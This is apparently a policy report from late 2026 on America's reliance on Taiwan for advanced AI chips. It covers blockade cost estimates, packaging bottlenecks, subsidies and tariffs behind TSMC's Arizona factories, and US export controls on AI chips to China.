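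None of those Blackwell chips would work without packaging. James (2026) reported in July, in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, that TSMC still sent all its Blackwell silicon from Arizona to Taiwan for this step. According to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, TSMC plans at least two packaging plants in Arizona but was still doing all its advanced packaging in Asia in December. Until those plants open, or other firms take on enough of the work, a blockade would keep the American factory from delivering finished AI chips almost as surely as it would the Taiwanese ones.

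Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips range from 62% to more than 90%, probably because analysts disagree about which chips count as advanced. The higher figure is more accurate for the newest AI chips, but the most detailed recent estimate of what a conflict would cost uses the lower one.

### What a conflict would cost

Bloomberg Economics published that estimate in February 2026, and Insurance Journal (2026) reprinted it in full. The percentages below are first-year losses in economic output.

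| Scenario | World | United States | China | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between the United States and China | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% | Trade between the two stops; outside China, output falls 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in other industries that use chips |
| Blockade of Taiwan lasting a year | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% | Output falls 60% in advanced electronics and 30% in industries such as cars; the United States and China put 50% tariffs on each other |
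| Higher tension without a major crisis | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | Taiwan loses a little trade; the United States and China put 25% tariffs on each other |

A war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion, more than the pandemic or the financial crisis of 2007–09. That figure assumes neither side uses nuclear weapons or attacks the other's homeland.

In the model, a factory that loses 30% of its chips makes 30% fewer products. This could overstate the damage, because companies would save scarce chips for their most valuable products and redesign others. It could also understate the damage, because one missing chip can stop a whole production line. If every industry that uses chips shut down completely, the world's loss in a war would exceed 15%. The estimate also leaves out any Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and the slump in investment that might follow if the AI boom ended.

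Bloomberg's economists assumed the blockade would last a year to make the scenarios comparable, but they think China would lift a real blockade, or others would break it, much sooner.

Bloomberg attributes the blockade losses "largely" to chips but gives no percentage. The share is hard to work out because, for each industry, the estimate counts only the larger of two harms, the harm from missing chips or the harm from lost exports.

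An older estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group, quoted in The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*, puts just over $2 trillion at risk in a blockade. Up to $1.6 trillion of that, or roughly three quarters, is revenue that companies would lose for lack of chips. This share is only a rough guide, because revenue includes the cost of parts bought from other companies and so overstates the loss of output.

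These estimates cover the whole economy, and most of the damage is to products such as phones and cars. But data centres that already have their chips would keep running through a blockade, so AI labs would keep their existing models and grow more slowly. China's AI companies, which rely more on chips from the Chinese foundry SMIC, might lose less growth than American ones and close some of the gap.

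The chance of such a crisis is even less certain than its cost. Bloomberg considers both war and a full blockade unlikely for now, and higher tension the most likely of its scenarios. Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning* (2026) cites an American intelligence assessment that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade and have no fixed timeline for unification.

Eyck Freymann of the Hoover Institution told Fox News that China's preferred plan is to take Taiwan without a fight. It could hold military drills, inspect ships and declare restricted zones until insurers and shipping companies stayed away. Iran unsettled world markets earlier in 2026 with limited interference in the Strait of Hormuz. A warning system designed to detect only an invasion fleet might miss a Chinese campaign of this kind.

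Even a small chance of a blockade makes the threat grave. Suppose the chance of a year-long blockade is 1% a year, an invented figure. Losing 3.2% of an American economy of about $30 trillion would cost nearly $1 trillion, so the expected loss would be about $10 billion a year. A measure that cut that expected loss by a fifth would be worth about $2 billion a year, which would justify a serious public programme but not unlimited spending on independence from Taiwan.

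### Whether buyers would pay for safer chips

The argument for government action is that chip buyers will not pay for a safer supply themselves. American-made chips cost over 25% more than Taiwanese ones, according to Mickle's New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. A company that pays extra has higher costs than its competitors every year, while many of the benefits in a crisis go to others.

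Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on Taiwanese chips. Moving a fifth of its orders to America at a 25% premium would cost it $500 million a year. If there is a 1% chance each year of losing Taiwan's supply, the American chips would have to save $50 billion when that happened for the move to break even. If they saved the company $20 billion and its customers, workers and suppliers another $40 billion, the move would be worth making for society but not for the company. (These figures are invented too.)

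A company might reasonably expect to save much more than this, because if it had chips when its competitors had none, it could charge almost any price. Bloomberg estimates that Apple could lose over 90% of its iPhone sales in a war, so Apple has a strong reason of its own to protect itself.

But managers may not count on a windfall. The government could claim scarce chips for defence, and investors tend to forgive a disaster that hits every company at once. Bill Wiseman, who co-leads the consulting firm McKinsey's semiconductor practice, described executives' reasoning as "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed". Manufacturers, in turn, will not build American factories without orders.

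Officials tried a mild intervention, which was to give companies better information. In July 2023 the heads of the CIA and national intelligence briefed the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm on evidence that China might move against Taiwan by 2027. Apple's Tim Cook said afterwards that he slept "with one eye open", according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't warned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, Tim Cook, and Lisa Su*. The companies still placed no major new orders for American-made chips. Without customers, Intel and Samsung could not meet the terms of their federal grants, and the government cut the grants by $2.3 billion in total, as UDN's *紐時：CIA曾向蘋果輝達等機密簡報中國犯台風險* reports.

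This episode supports the argument less clearly than it first appears to. Many in the industry thought TSMC made better chips than Intel, which is a good reason to buy from TSMC regardless of the risk. Executives at an earlier briefing in 2021 also doubted the threat, because taking Taiwan would damage China's economy and because much of what officials told them had already been in the news. Some may have been willing to pay for a safer supply but thought the danger was small.

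Large buyers have since begun to diversify. In Mint's *Inside Apple’s push to build an all-American chip*, Apple's head of procurement says the company buys "as much of the output of this fab as we can". Apple expected to get more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026 and has been studying whether Intel could manufacture for it. Nvidia has promised to order millions of Blackwell chips from Arizona.

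These orders are a small part of what the companies need. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that Apple would sell 245 million iPhones in 2026, and that all but 4 million would contain an advanced chip that only Taiwan makes. Nvidia expected to spend $150 billion a year in Taiwan. The orders are also weak evidence of what either company would have done on its own, because Apple was hoping for tariff exemptions and Nvidia made its commitment under pressure from the Trump administration.

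Demand for advanced chips is so high that customers will take them from almost anywhere. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked at the December ceremony that he had no more wafers to share. Full factories in Arizona therefore don't prove that buyers value safety either. A better test would be whether buyers kept paying more for American-made chips once Taiwan had spare capacity.

Companies are protecting themselves, but on balance more slowly than the possible losses to everyone else would justify, and much of what they have done followed government pressure.

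### Stockpiles, memory and lithography

Stockpiling chips could be cheaper than making them somewhere expensive. McKinsey's 2022 industry report found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months, but Bloomberg's economists think stocks would run out within weeks of a blockade. If a blockade lasted only a few months, a larger stockpile could keep some industries running, and it would be just as useful after an earthquake.

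Stockpiles suit older chip designs much better than AI chips. Carmakers use older designs for years, so a stored chip keeps most of its value. An AI chip loses value quickly as newer ones appear, and a lab that stored thousands of Blackwell chips would be paying for machines it could have used to train models. Stockpiling during a shortage also keeps chips from buyers who want them now. Stocks of older chips for cars, hospitals and weapons therefore look like good value, but for frontier AI the case for factories outside Taiwan is stronger.

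No stockpile would last long enough if war destroyed the factories. The government could still aim to secure only enough chips for weapons and essential services, which probably need far fewer advanced wafers than phones and data centres do. That would be a milder measure than trying to move half the industry.

The focus on TSMC is also open to question, because AI chips depend on many other suppliers. Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* cites SK Hynix in memory and ASML in lithography as reasons new American factories would still depend on a global supply chain. An Arizona factory that replaced all of TSMC's Taiwanese output would need Dutch machines to expand, and most of its AI chips would need Korean memory.

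If a country could make silicon for 900,000 AI chips a month but package only 50,000, it could finish only 50,000 chips a month. This is a good reason for the United States to prioritize packaging.

But the suppliers do not all carry the same risk. If TSMC stopped production, most production of new AI chips would stop too. If ASML stopped selling machines, factories that already had them could keep producing for some time, as long as they could get parts and repairs. ASML is also in the Netherlands, which China cannot blockade. Memory is more exposed because much of it is made in South Korea. Bloomberg expects a war over Taiwan to cut South Korea's output by 23%, so the war could interrupt supplies of both processors and memory. Micron, an American memory manufacturer, offers some protection.

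Dependence on ASML and SK Hynix is a sound objection to seeking complete self-sufficiency, but a weak objection to reducing the largest risk first.

### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan see American dependence on its chips as protection, which they call the silicon shield. The idea is that China will not attack an island whose chips its economy needs, and that the United States and its allies will defend Taiwan because they need the chips too. Joseph Nye similarly argued that states with entangled economies are less likely to launch cyberattacks that would also hurt themselves.

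Taiwan tries to preserve the shield by requiring TSMC's overseas factories to stay at least one generation behind those at home. UDN's summaries of the December New York Times report describe this as a legal requirement, while MacRumors' *Tim Cook Warned by CIA That China Could Move on Taiwan* (2026) calls it an unofficial policy.

TSMC's Arizona factories are about two generations behind those in Taiwan, which is further than the rule requires, so the rule may not be what holds them back. TSMC prefers to introduce new processes near its research laboratories, and its finance chief, Wendell Huang, says the most advanced technology will always start in Taiwan, according to Kommersant's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*. He also mentioned shortages of construction workers and infrastructure in Arizona. Even if Taiwan dropped the rule, the gap would probably take years to close.

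Chips probably do little to deter China from attacking Taiwan. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite the economic harm it could expect, and Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, used that example when he urged chip executives to study their dependence on Taiwan. China would have strong economic reasons to avoid a war even if Taiwan made no chips. About $1.3 trillion of its trade passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies report cited in Prokerala's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). If the risk to that trade didn't deter an attack, the risk to the chip supply might not either.

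Steve Tsang, who directs the China Institute at SOAS in London, thinks Xi Jinping will use force only if he expects Taiwan to surrender without a fight or expects to win even if the United States intervenes. On that view, Taiwan's chip industry protects it mainly by giving the United States a reason to intervene. But the American commitment to Taiwan predates the island's leading role in chips, and originally rested on geopolitics, respect for democracy and containing China. Nobody can tell how much the chips have helped keep the peace, because these other reasons applied at the same time.

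Dependence on Taiwan's chips could even discourage the United States from helping Taiwan. During a partial blockade, China could offer to let chip shipments through if American ships stayed away. An American president facing a market crash might be tempted to accept, but less so if the United States could make and package enough advanced chips at home.

Moving production to America could weaken Taiwan's protection by giving the United States less to lose, or strengthen it by making the United States harder to blackmail. Neither effect is likely to be large while Arizona makes about a tenth as many advanced wafers as Taiwan. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in July that American capacity was unlikely ever to match Taiwan's, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

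## Paying and pressing companies to make chips at home

Chipmakers build where they expect to earn the most, and building in America is expensive. TSMC's construction costs there are four to five times what they are in Taiwan, according to Herald Business' *'No scraps left for rivals'*. The gap for finished chips is much smaller, because the machines in a factory are its largest expense and cost about the same anywhere. In 2025 Lisa Su, the head of AMD, which is a customer of TSMC's Arizona plant, put that gap at 5% to 20%, while the New York Times put it at over 25%. A government that wants the factory at home can pay the company to build it, or make it more expensive to supply the country from abroad.

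### How each tool works

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for grants and loans to chip factories. The Commerce Department chooses the projects and usually pays a grant in stages as the company meets agreed targets. This lets officials attach conditions, but they have to guess the least the company would accept. A loan is worth less to the company than a grant of the same size, because the company must repay it and gains only from easier terms.

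The Act also created a tax credit for investment in chip factories and in factories that make chipmaking machines. In 2025 Congress raised it from 25% to 35% for property that enters service after that year. Every company that qualifies receives the credit, and the government pays cash if it exceeds the company's tax bill. This prevents officials from favouring particular companies, but it also means they must give the credit to companies that would have built without it.

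Construction must begin by 31 December 2026. Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near* explains that pouring foundations counts as a start, but planning, permits and site clearing do not. Spending 5% of the cost also counts. On 19 November, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to extend the deadline by five years (iNews24, a Korean news site, 2026). Samsung's and TSMC's main American factories are in those two states.

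Guaranteed purchases deal with a different problem, a factory without customers. Intel and Samsung lost part of their federal grants for that reason. In the early 1960s the Apollo and Minuteman missile programmes bought most of the integrated circuits that American firms made, which gave the firms a reason to expand and learn to make the circuits cheaply. A government could do something similar today by paying buyers the difference between the American and Taiwanese prices. It would pay only for chips that were made, but it could end up supporting an uncompetitive factory for years.

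The government can also use tariffs, which make foreign chips more expensive for American buyers and cost the Treasury nothing. If a tariff exempts companies that build in America, it also rewards them for building there. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that the commerce secretary finds to be a threat to national security.

| Tool | Terms in December 2026 | Main weakness |
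|---|---|---|
| Grants and loans | $39 billion programme under the CHIPS Act | Officials may overpay, or back the wrong project |
| Tax credit | 35% of qualifying investment if construction starts by 31 December 2026 | Pays for factories that companies would have built anyway |
| Guaranteed purchases | Defense Production Act allows purchase commitments for defence needs | Can keep an uncompetitive factory open |
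| Section 232 tariff | 25% on a narrow group of AI chips, with wide exemptions | Buyers pay more, including those building data centres |

### A narrow tariff and a broad threat

The 25% tariff took effect on 15 January 2026. It covers advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* (2026). The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public agencies, and consumer and civil industrial products.

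Few American buyers have to pay the 25% tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes it as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States. Importers can usually reclaim customs duties on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out, so they still pay the tariff on chips that only pass through the country. The tariff may raise money, but it gives TSMC almost no reason to move production to Arizona.

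The pressure on companies comes from a possible second phase, which the proclamation describes as a "significant" tariff on a much wider range of chips, with relief for companies that invest in American production. In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would pay nothing and others should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* (2026) reported that the government had still not announced the broader tariff in late November.

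Taiwan has already negotiated terms for Section 232 duties in a January 2026 agreement, which the US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* summarises. A Taiwanese company building an American factory may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity free of these duties during construction, and up to 1.5 times once it is finished. A company building a plant for 30,000 wafers a month could bring in 75,000 wafers' worth of chips a month during construction and 45,000 afterwards. It would pay a duty of at most 15% on imports above the quota, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

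This design rewards companies for starting another factory as soon as they finish one. It also gives them some reason to finish slowly, though the larger allowance lasts only for an approved construction period.

A chip tariff may also fail to reach most chips, because they enter the United States inside phones, servers and other finished goods. The proclamation allows for tariffs on such products too. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, cites an estimate by CCIA that ending the data-centre exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year. CCIA represents large technology companies, which would pay much of the tariff, so the figure may be high. But it is hard to dispute that ending the exemption would harm the economy, since TSMC could not replace its Taiwanese output from Arizona for many years. Lutnick's review of the data-centre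 market was due on 1 July, but the department had not published it by late August.

### What TSMC has promised and what it has built

TSMC announced its Arizona project in May 2020, and the planned investment has since grown to 22 times the original figure.

| Date | Total planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | TSMC announces one factory |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | TSMC adds a second, four months after the CHIPS Act |
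| April 2024 | $65 billion | TSMC adds a third as it agrees preliminary terms for a federal grant |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | TSMC adds $100 billion while Trump threatens chip tariffs |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | TSMC adds another $100 billion, citing demand |

At the groundbreaking on 4 December 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was there "to announce another 100 billion", according to The Standard's *TSMC chief announces $100 billion US investment* (2026). Trump then said the total had reached $365 billion. TSMC afterwards explained that it had already announced this money in July, and that the official total was still $265 billion. A White House official nevertheless repeated the higher figure, as Boursorama's *TSMC affirme n'avoir pas augmenté son investissement dans son usine de l'Arizona* reported.

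TSMC plans to build ten chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona. Only one factory is working, and it began volume production in late 2024, more than four years after TSMC announced it. TSMC is installing machines in the second and expects volume production there in the second half of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). In July the third was under construction, and the fourth and the first packaging plant were at a preliminary stage.

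Most of Taiwan's other promises have also yet to be carried out. The January agreement includes $250 billion of investment by Taiwanese companies and $250 billion of government credit guarantees to support further investment. The first round of financing was $800 million, and Taiwan's government has said it will not rush into a second, according to UDN's *半導體赴美投資享2.5倍豁免 經部力爭晶片鏈豁免美關稅*.

### Subsidy, tariffs or demand

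Both American parties claim credit for TSMC's Arizona project. On 4 December, Trump credited his tariffs, while The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom* attributes the plant's beginnings to President Biden's CHIPS Act. TSMC announced the plant during Trump's first term, two years before the Act and well before the chip tariffs.

Subsidies were still relevant. TSMC said in 2020 that it was relying on federal and state support, and Congress began debating what became the CHIPS Act the following month. The government eventually awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans. The tax credit was worth much more. Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* cites a Peterson Institute estimate of $16.25 billion for the $65 billion plan, based on the old 25% rate. Together the grant and credit would cover about 35% of the cost, which is enough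 to influence where a company builds.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that most of this money rewards companies for what they would have done anyway. It cites Jack Salmon's finding that 65% of the CHIPS grant money he could match went to projects announced before the Act became law. That 65% consists of 27% for projects announced before the bill was introduced and 38% for projects announced while Congress was considering it. Companies may have announced the second group because they expected help. Cato replies that spending before the law passed did not qualify for the credit, which gave companies a reason to wait. But a company can announce a factory early and still wait for the subsidy before it spends much.

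The government's cost for each extra dollar of investment depends heavily on how much investment would have happened without the credit. If half would have happened anyway, a 35% credit costs the government 70 cents per extra dollar. If two-thirds would have, it costs $1.05, and the government would spend less by paying for the extra factories outright.

The case for the tariffs rests mainly on TSMC's March 2025 pledge. Lutnick said TSMC was coming because "they can avoid paying tariffs", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Trump*. The timing fits his explanation, and a company that sells most of its chips to American customers would want to stay on good terms with the president. But the January 2026 tariff exempted nearly everything those customers use in the United States, so the threat of tariffs must have influenced TSMC more than the tariff itself.

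TSMC attributes its additional $100 billion US investment to demand. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, spoke of "multiyear structural demand" and of leaving nothing for competitors. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the trade agreement with Taiwan for the investment, although it also quotes Wei citing customer demand.

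Demand helps explain why TSMC is building so many factories, but it is a weaker explanation for why they are in Arizona. Construction is much cheaper in Taiwan, so a company responding only to demand would expand there until it ran short of land, power or engineers. Something else must make America attractive, such as subsidies, tariff threats or customers who want a second source. Hindustan Times reports that TSMC told Texas officials a property tax reduction would help decide whether it builds a $22.6 billion factory there. Companies have a strong incentive to tell officials this, but it suggests that public money still matters even when demand is very strong.

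The most plausible explanation is that subsidies did the most to bring the first three factories to America, tariff threats helped produce the 2025 pledge, and the AI boom made the later expansion affordable. These causes overlapped, so nobody can reliably measure how much each contributed. The December groundbreaking came 27 days before the tax credit's deadline, so a subsidy may have determined when construction started even on a factory that TSMC attributes to demand.

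### An illustration: domestic factories as insurance

Domestic factories are like insurance, because the country pays more for chips every year to reduce its loss if Taiwan's supply stops. The capacity pays for itself when *pL* > *C*, where *p* is the yearly chance of a crisis, *L* is the loss averted and *C* is the extra yearly cost. For example, if domestic capacity cost an extra $10 billion a year and would avert $500 billion of loss in a crisis (both figures are invented), *p* would have to be above 10/500, or 2%, which is one crisis every 50 years on average.

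If four fifths of the chips from the new factories still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the factories would avert only $100 billion in losses, and the chance of a crisis would have to exceed 10% a year for them to pay for themselves. If all the chips had to go there, the factories would avert nothing. Spending another $1 billion a year to package everything at home would lower the threshold from 10% to 2.2%. This is a strong argument for finishing TSMC's two packaging plants before its later chip factories.

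The factories might also raise the chance of a crisis by weakening Taiwan's silicon shield, or lower it by making America harder to blackmail. Let *T* be the country's total loss in a crisis without the factories, and *x* the change the factories cause in the yearly chance of a crisis. The factories are worth their cost when *pL* − *x*(*T* − *L*) > *C*. The table assumes *T* is $1 trillion.

| Case | Yearly chance of a crisis above which the factories pay |
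|---|---|
| Factories work independently of Taiwan | 2% |
| Four fifths of their chips need Taiwanese packaging | 10% |
| All their chips need Taiwanese packaging | They never pay |
| They raise the yearly chance of a crisis by 1 percentage point | 3% |
| They lower it by 1 percentage point | 1% |

Here *T* counts only American losses. If it counted Bloomberg's estimate of a $10.6 trillion global loss from a war, a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the yearly chance of war would cost about $10 billion a year, as much as the factories themselves, and an equal fall would save as much. Nobody can estimate the chance of war that precisely, so officials should be wary of arguments for or against the factories that rest mainly on deterrence.

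The yearly cost in the illustration is close to what the federal government is actually spending. Official estimates imply that the tax credit will cost more than $70 billion under current law. With the $39 billion for grants and loans, that comes to about $11 billion a year over ten years. Some of this is a transfer to shareholders rather than a real cost to the country.

### Whether governments do this well

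TSMC is the best example of successful state support. In the 1970s Taiwan's government set up a research institute that licensed chip technology from the American company RCA and trained engineers to use it. In 1987 the government provided about 48% of TSMC's starting capital and pressed wealthy Taiwanese families to contribute. The Dutch company Philips took 27.5% and supplied production technology. Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, ran the company and had the idea of making only chips that other firms designed.

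TSMC was a better bet than most because it had an experienced manager and a partner with working technology. It also had to win foreign customers, so officials could quickly see whether it was any good. But judging such policies by their most successful case exaggerates how well they work. Taiwan's government also encouraged companies to make memory chips, and they lost a great deal of money. In 2009 the government tried and failed to merge them into one national company.

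The American consortium SEMATECH had a more modest purpose. Fourteen chip companies formed it in 1987, when Japanese competitors were overtaking them, and the federal government contributed about $100 million a year until 1996. American firms regained the lead in world chip sales in the early 1990s. SEMATECH contributed to this recovery by helping companies work with their equipment suppliers, but Intel's success with microprocessors, a trade agreement with Japan and new Korean competitors in memory chips also helped. SEMATECH also supported GCA, an American lithography company, but GCA still closed in 1993.

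*High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), by the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, compared SEMATECH's members with other chip companies and estimated that the consortium led members to cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year in total. Members probably spent less because they shared results and stopped duplicating each other's work. This made research more efficient, but it weakens the case for public money, because companies that save so much have good reason to pay for the consortium themselves, as they did when federal funding ended.

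China has spent far more. Its national chip fund began in 2014 with about $20 billion, and a third round in 2024 raised about $47.5 billion, more than the whole CHIPS Act programme of grants and loans. The money helped SMIC and the memory maker YMTC grow into serious manufacturers. It also attracted fraud and waste. A Wuhan chip company backed by local officials collapsed without producing any commercial chips, and in 2022 investigators detained several of the national fund's managers.

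Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, cites flat screens as a warning of what long-term subsidies can do. According to iNews24, he says China made almost none in 2004 and held 72% of the market for liquid-crystal displays by 2024. Chips are a harder case for China because its chipmakers, unlike its screen makers, cannot buy the best machines from abroad. Market share is also weak evidence of whether the money was well spent. *Picking Winners?* (2022), by Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren, found little evidence that subsidies made listed Chinese companies across many industries more productive. A government that mainly wants independence from foreign suppliers might still accept that result.

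The broadest evidence comes from *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), by Pinelopi Goldberg, Réka Juhász and colleagues. They found that government support had been vital to the industry's growth nearly everywhere, and that China's subsidies were not unusual for the size of its market. They also found that companies learn less from production volume than commonly believed, and that much of what they learn spreads to other countries through licences, foreign investment and shared customers.

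These findings favour paying a capable foreign company to build factories, as the CHIPS Act does with TSMC, over trying to create a national champion from nothing. A government can judge whether a factory produces good chips much more easily than which start-up will learn to make them. But paying TSMC to build in America leaves its research in Taiwan, so it protects America better against a blockade of a few months than against the permanent loss of the island.

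### Higher costs, favoured firms and subsidy races

All insurance costs money, so the objection to higher costs is strongest against building more capacity than a crisis would require. It also applies to measures that make American factories more expensive. In August Trump signed a 15% tariff on polysilicon, the raw material of silicon wafers, to start on 4 December. Chip-related companies with American investments can get exemptions, according to *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* (Chuang, 2026). Without exemptions, the government would be paying companies to build factories while taxing the raw material of the wafers they use.

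The money also goes to very few companies. Cato found that 19 listed companies had disclosed $14.7 billion in credits, and that Intel, in which the government now holds a stake, accounted for two thirds of that. Defenders can fairly reply that few companies know how to make advanced chips, and that a credit with published rules leaves officials little room for favouritism. Tariff exemptions leave more room, because the January proclamation lets the commerce secretary exempt any other use that strengthens American supply chains. This gives companies a reason to please the secretary.

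Tariffs invite retaliation more than subsidies do, because they take sales directly from another country. The United States already charges a 50% tariff on Chinese chips and has scheduled a further tariff for June 2027 at a rate not yet announced, according to Mondaq's *Blank Slate Or Bargaining Chip?*. China could respond by restricting the minerals that chipmakers need, as it did with gallium and germanium in 2023 after American export controls. China may subsidize its own chip industry whatever America does, as is often argued, but it still chooses when to restrict minerals.

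Allies compete with subsidies too. The European Union wants to mobilise €43 billion for chips by 2030, Germany promised €5 billion for a TSMC plant in Dresden, and Japan has helped pay for TSMC's factories in Kumamoto. Governments can waste money by bidding against each other for the same factory. But if knowledge spreads between countries, as Goldberg and colleagues found, each country gains something from its allies' spending.

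A factory in Dresden would also keep running through a blockade of Taiwan, and the United States could buy from it. Allies could therefore divide the work and share the cost, with one country specializing in packaging and another in memory. American tariff relief discourages this, because Taiwanese companies earn a larger duty-free quota only by building in the United States.

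## Controlling who receives advanced chips

Export controls are meant to keep chips from a rival, usually China, while a factory in Arizona gives American companies another source of chips. A government can deny chips to a rival without securing its own supply, or the reverse, and sometimes one policy harms the other. The two can look the same when chips are scarce, because a chip that Nvidia can't sell in Shanghai is available to a buyer in Texas.

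Suppose Nvidia can supply 100 chips. American customers want 90, and Chinese customers want 30 and will pay more. Without any rule, the Americans might get only 70. A right of first refusal would give them 90 and leave 10 for China. A ban on sales to China would also give the Americans 90, but Nvidia would have to find another buyer for the last 10. If American demand rose to 130, the Americans would get all 100 chips under either rule. A ban could leave them with fewer chips if China retaliated by withholding minerals that chipmakers need.

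### American controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for Chinese customers, and a year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to cover those chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip exports worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Also in 2025, officials stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and then allowed them again. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200.

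The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had refused licences for such chips by default, and now they judge each application on its merits. An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order or take foundry capacity from American customers. It may ship to China at most half as many of the chips as it ships to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

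The January rule is therefore meant to secure chips for American buyers while relaxing restrictions on chip exports to China. Oddly, a Chinese company can get a case-by-case review for a data centre in China, but officials still apply a presumption of denial if it wants the chips for one in Malaysia.

Few H200s reached Chinese data centres. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors, and about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips, without giving a reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the latest quarter, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China*.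 In early December, Washington still allowed H200 sales to China, but Nvidia was not selling any there. Sales of its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China remained illegal.

### Rented chips and Southeast Asia

Chinese companies that can't buy the best chips can rent time on them in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented capacity abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

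A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' remote access to US AI chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is roughly the trillions of operations a chip does each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence if they want to keep their Chinese customers. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

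Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diversion. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier reports each month, but the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule introduces a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

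The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. According to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore expects new projects to be delayed by months because lenders will wait until they know when the chips will arrive. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. But Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because so many other customers were waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If Kress is right, the rule denies chips to Chinese companies and shortens the wait for other customers.

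The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The bureau had long advised that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, a position that also weakened its June order against Anthropic's models. WilmerHale points out that the bureau had supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests officials once thought they lacked it.

### Five bills

| Bill | Aim | Mechanism | Status on 4 December 2026 |
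|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Deny China the best chips | A ban on the best chips, and notice to Congress before sales of weaker ones | In the final defence package, not yet passed |
| Chip Security Act | Catch diverted chips | Location or inventory checks after export | In the final defence package, not yet passed |
| Match Act | Stop China replacing the chips | Pressure on allied toolmakers | In the final defence package, not yet passed |
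| Remote Access Security Act | Control rented computing | New legal power for the Commerce Department | Passed the House, not law |
| GAIN AI Act | Secure chips for American buyers | Domestic customers come first | Passed the Senate in 2025, then dropped |

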